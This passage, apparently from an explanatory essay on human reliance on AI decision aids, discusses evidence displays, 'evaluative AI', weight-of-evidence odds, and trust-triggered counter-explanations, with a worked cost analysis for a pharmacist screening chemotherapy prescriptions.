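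Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In the earlier experiment with links, people opened a source in only about a quarter of tasks. Placing the evidence in the window probably helped, but there were also just two documents per claim, the written explanations referred to them directly, and fact-checking itself may encourage people to look at evidence. Every group had the documents in the same place, so this experiment did not test placement either.

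Participants chose to use the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no reliable difference to these choices. The researchers suggest that access to the evidence made up for differences between the explanations, which is plausible, but they had no comparison group without the evidence. Participants could also choose to "do more research" without penalty, whereas a pharmacist who did so for a quarter of sound recommendations would soon have a backlog.

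A written explanation also made people check the evidence less. In the group without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some of the people who skipped documents may have saved time sensibly, because the explanation quoted the relevant passages. But someone who reads only the explanation will not notice if it quotes a document out of context.

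For the pharmacist, the equivalent would be showing the kidney result, its date and the dosing guideline beside "reject", instead of a bar labelled "kidney function". She could then check the reason without leaving the screen. The documents would still need to identify their sources. The researchers removed the sources to avoid bias, and some participants tried to guess a document's reliability from its style or its use of statistics.

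### In place of a recommendation

In pilot sessions for the fact-checking study, some people concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers changed the task to draw attention back to the AI, but a designer could instead remove the verdict. Tim Miller proposed this in 2023 under the name evaluative AI. *Show me the evidence* describes it as presenting evidence for and against each possible outcome without recommending one.

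With evaluative AI, a pharmacist who skips the evidence has no recommendation to follow, so she must decide from the patient's record alone. Like the "judicial" designs described earlier, evaluative AI could also counter confirmatory search by showing both sides.

Miller's proposal builds on an earlier method based on the weight of evidence. This measures how strongly a fact favours one answer over another:

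weight towards "reject" = log₂ (how common the fact is when "reject" is right ÷ how common it is when "confirm" is right)

Suppose weak kidney function appears in 60% of cisplatin prescriptions that should be rejected and 10% of those that should be confirmed. Its weight is log₂(60/10), or about 2.6 towards "reject". A normal blood count appears in 50% of prescriptions that should be rejected and 75% of those that should be confirmed, so its weight is log₂(75/50), or about 0.6 towards "confirm". If the two facts are independent within each group, their weights combine to 2 towards "reject", which multiplies the odds that the prescription should be rejected by four.

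If only one such prescription in five should be rejected, the odds in favor of rejecting start at 1 to 4, and evidence that multiplies them by four makes them even. The pharmacist might still conclude that she should obviously reject, because she can read all of the evidence, and the evidence can be correct, and she can still forget how common unsafe prescriptions are. If the tool calculated these odds for her, it would in effect be recommending a decision again.

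Removing the recommendation also removes its benefits. The veterinary AI was right in most of its disagreements with the radiologists, so a version that only listed evidence might have lost much of that advantage. Weighing two sides for every routine prescription would also take time. And if the tool relies on an old kidney result, the evidence on both sides may be out of date.

*Show me the evidence* notes that few studies have tested the role of evidence in AI-assisted decisions. Research on counter-explanations, which give reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, is closely related. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) cites three studies in which evidence for alternatives reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. In the paper's own experiments, counter-explanations worked better when they appeared only at moments of high trust than when they appeared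 every time. In one task, people who always saw them did worse at high trust than people who never saw them. These results suggest that counterarguments can lose their effect when they are shown constantly. The AI still made a recommendation in these experiments, so they do not show what would happen without one.

### Only when needed

If users stop noticing an explanation that is always shown, a tool could show it only in selected cases. The tool would need some signal to select those cases, and any such signal can fail.

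| Signal | When the explanation appears | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user asks for it | The recommendation looks fine, so the user does not ask |
| Disagreement | The user's own first answer differs from the tool's | The user and the tool make the same mistake |
| Low confidence | The tool's confidence falls below a set level | The tool is confident and wrong |
| Low trust | The user's trust falls below a set level | The user trusts a wrong recommendation |

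Srinivasan and Thomason tested the last signal. Participants worked through 30 problems, either school science questions or medical diagnoses. For each one, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Each group had 20 doctors in the diagnosis experiments and 30 people in the science experiments.

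In a preliminary study, doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then added a short written explanation supporting the AI's answer whenever trust was 4 or lower. In these cases, under-reliance fell by 13% to 31% across the three experiments, and final decisions became 10% to 19% more accurate. Showing another group an explanation with every problem brought no similar benefit, and it made doctors less accurate in the diagnosis task. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always get explanations see many misleading ones and eventually stop trusting explanations at all.

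Participants had to wait 15 seconds after an explanation appeared before they could answer, so the wait could have helped as well. In a separate experiment, the researchers showed the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds when trust was low, which did not reduce under-reliance. That makes the explanation the more likely cause, although the ten-second wait came before the recommendation. The researchers also pooled answers across participants, so a few persistently distrustful people could have strongly influenced the results.

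Over-reliance was worst when users' trust was high, so a supporting explanation shown at low trust does nothing to reduce it. Srinivasan and Thomason showed counter-explanations when trust was high, which reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. A ten-second pause at high trust also helped. Using supporting explanations at low trust and counter-explanations at high trust in the same session gave the best overall results.

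The main obstacle is knowing how much the user trusts the tool. Asking the pharmacist to rate her trust after every prescription would itself interrupt her work. The researchers tried to infer trust from the AI's recent accuracy and similar information, but estimates from the best of five methods correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings, and none of the methods was good at detecting when trust was especially high or low. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, so their trust could respond to the AI's mistakes, whereas pharmacists screening prescriptions rarely get such quick feedback.

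A confident wrong recommendation can fail to trigger the first three signals, and the fourth as well if the user trusts the tool. Suppose the tool recommends "confirm" with 97% confidence, using a kidney result of 75 from three months ago although the latest result is 42. The pharmacist has seen the same old result in the patient's summary, so she also favours "confirm". She does not ask for an explanation, her answer matches the tool's, its confidence is high, and she trusts it because it has worked well all week. As a result, she never sees the explanation that would have shown the date of the kidney result.

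Shared mistakes like this may be common. The AI in the veterinary study was wrong on about 6% of findings. The radiologists who judged first correctly disagreed with it on about 3.5% of findings, as calculated above, so both were wrong on the remaining 2.5%. Allowing for rounding, the radiologists shared between a third and a half of the AI's errors. If explanations had appeared only after a disagreement, the radiologists would have seen none for these shared errors.

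The tool could also use a signal that depends on neither its confidence nor the pharmacist's opinion, such as a kidney result more than a week old. This would catch the error in the example, but only because someone had foreseen that kind of failure.

### Two hundred prescriptions a day

Suppose a pharmacist screens 200 prescriptions a day with an AI tool that gets 5% of them, or ten, wrong. If each explanation takes her 30 seconds, showing one with every prescription would add 100 minutes to her day. Showing explanations only for the tenth of prescriptions that the tool flags would add ten minutes.

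The flag catches half of the ten errors, so the 20 flagged prescriptions include five. For the table, we again assume that reading the explanation reveals 30% of the errors she would otherwise let through.

| Explanation step on | Time a day | Errors reached | Errors caught on average | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prescription | 100 minutes | 10 | 3 | 33 minutes |
| The flagged tenth | 10 minutes | 5 | 1.5 | 7 minutes |
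| A random tenth | 10 minutes | 1 | 0.3 | 33 minutes |

With the flag, each minute of reading catches five times as many errors, but the flag misses five errors a day, and no explanation is shown for those. Showing explanations for the other 180 prescriptions would take 90 more minutes a day and catch another 1.5 errors on average, or one an hour. For chemotherapy drugs, a hospital might well decide that this is worth the extra time.

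These figures assume that she reads every explanation she sees. If she reads 90% of explanations when they appear only on flagged prescriptions, but 40% when they appear on every prescription, she catches 5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.35 errors in the first case and 10 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.2 in the second. With this flag, she catches more errors when every prescription has an explanation only if she reads those explanations more than half as often as she would read the flagged ones. A hospital would have to measure both reading rates before choosing.

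The hospital would also have to find out how many errors the flag misses, which it cannot learn from the flagged cases alone. A second pharmacist could fully recheck a random 18 of the 180 unflagged prescriptions each day, or 360 over 20 working days. If the pharmacist found ten errors, the hospital could estimate that the flag missed about five a day.
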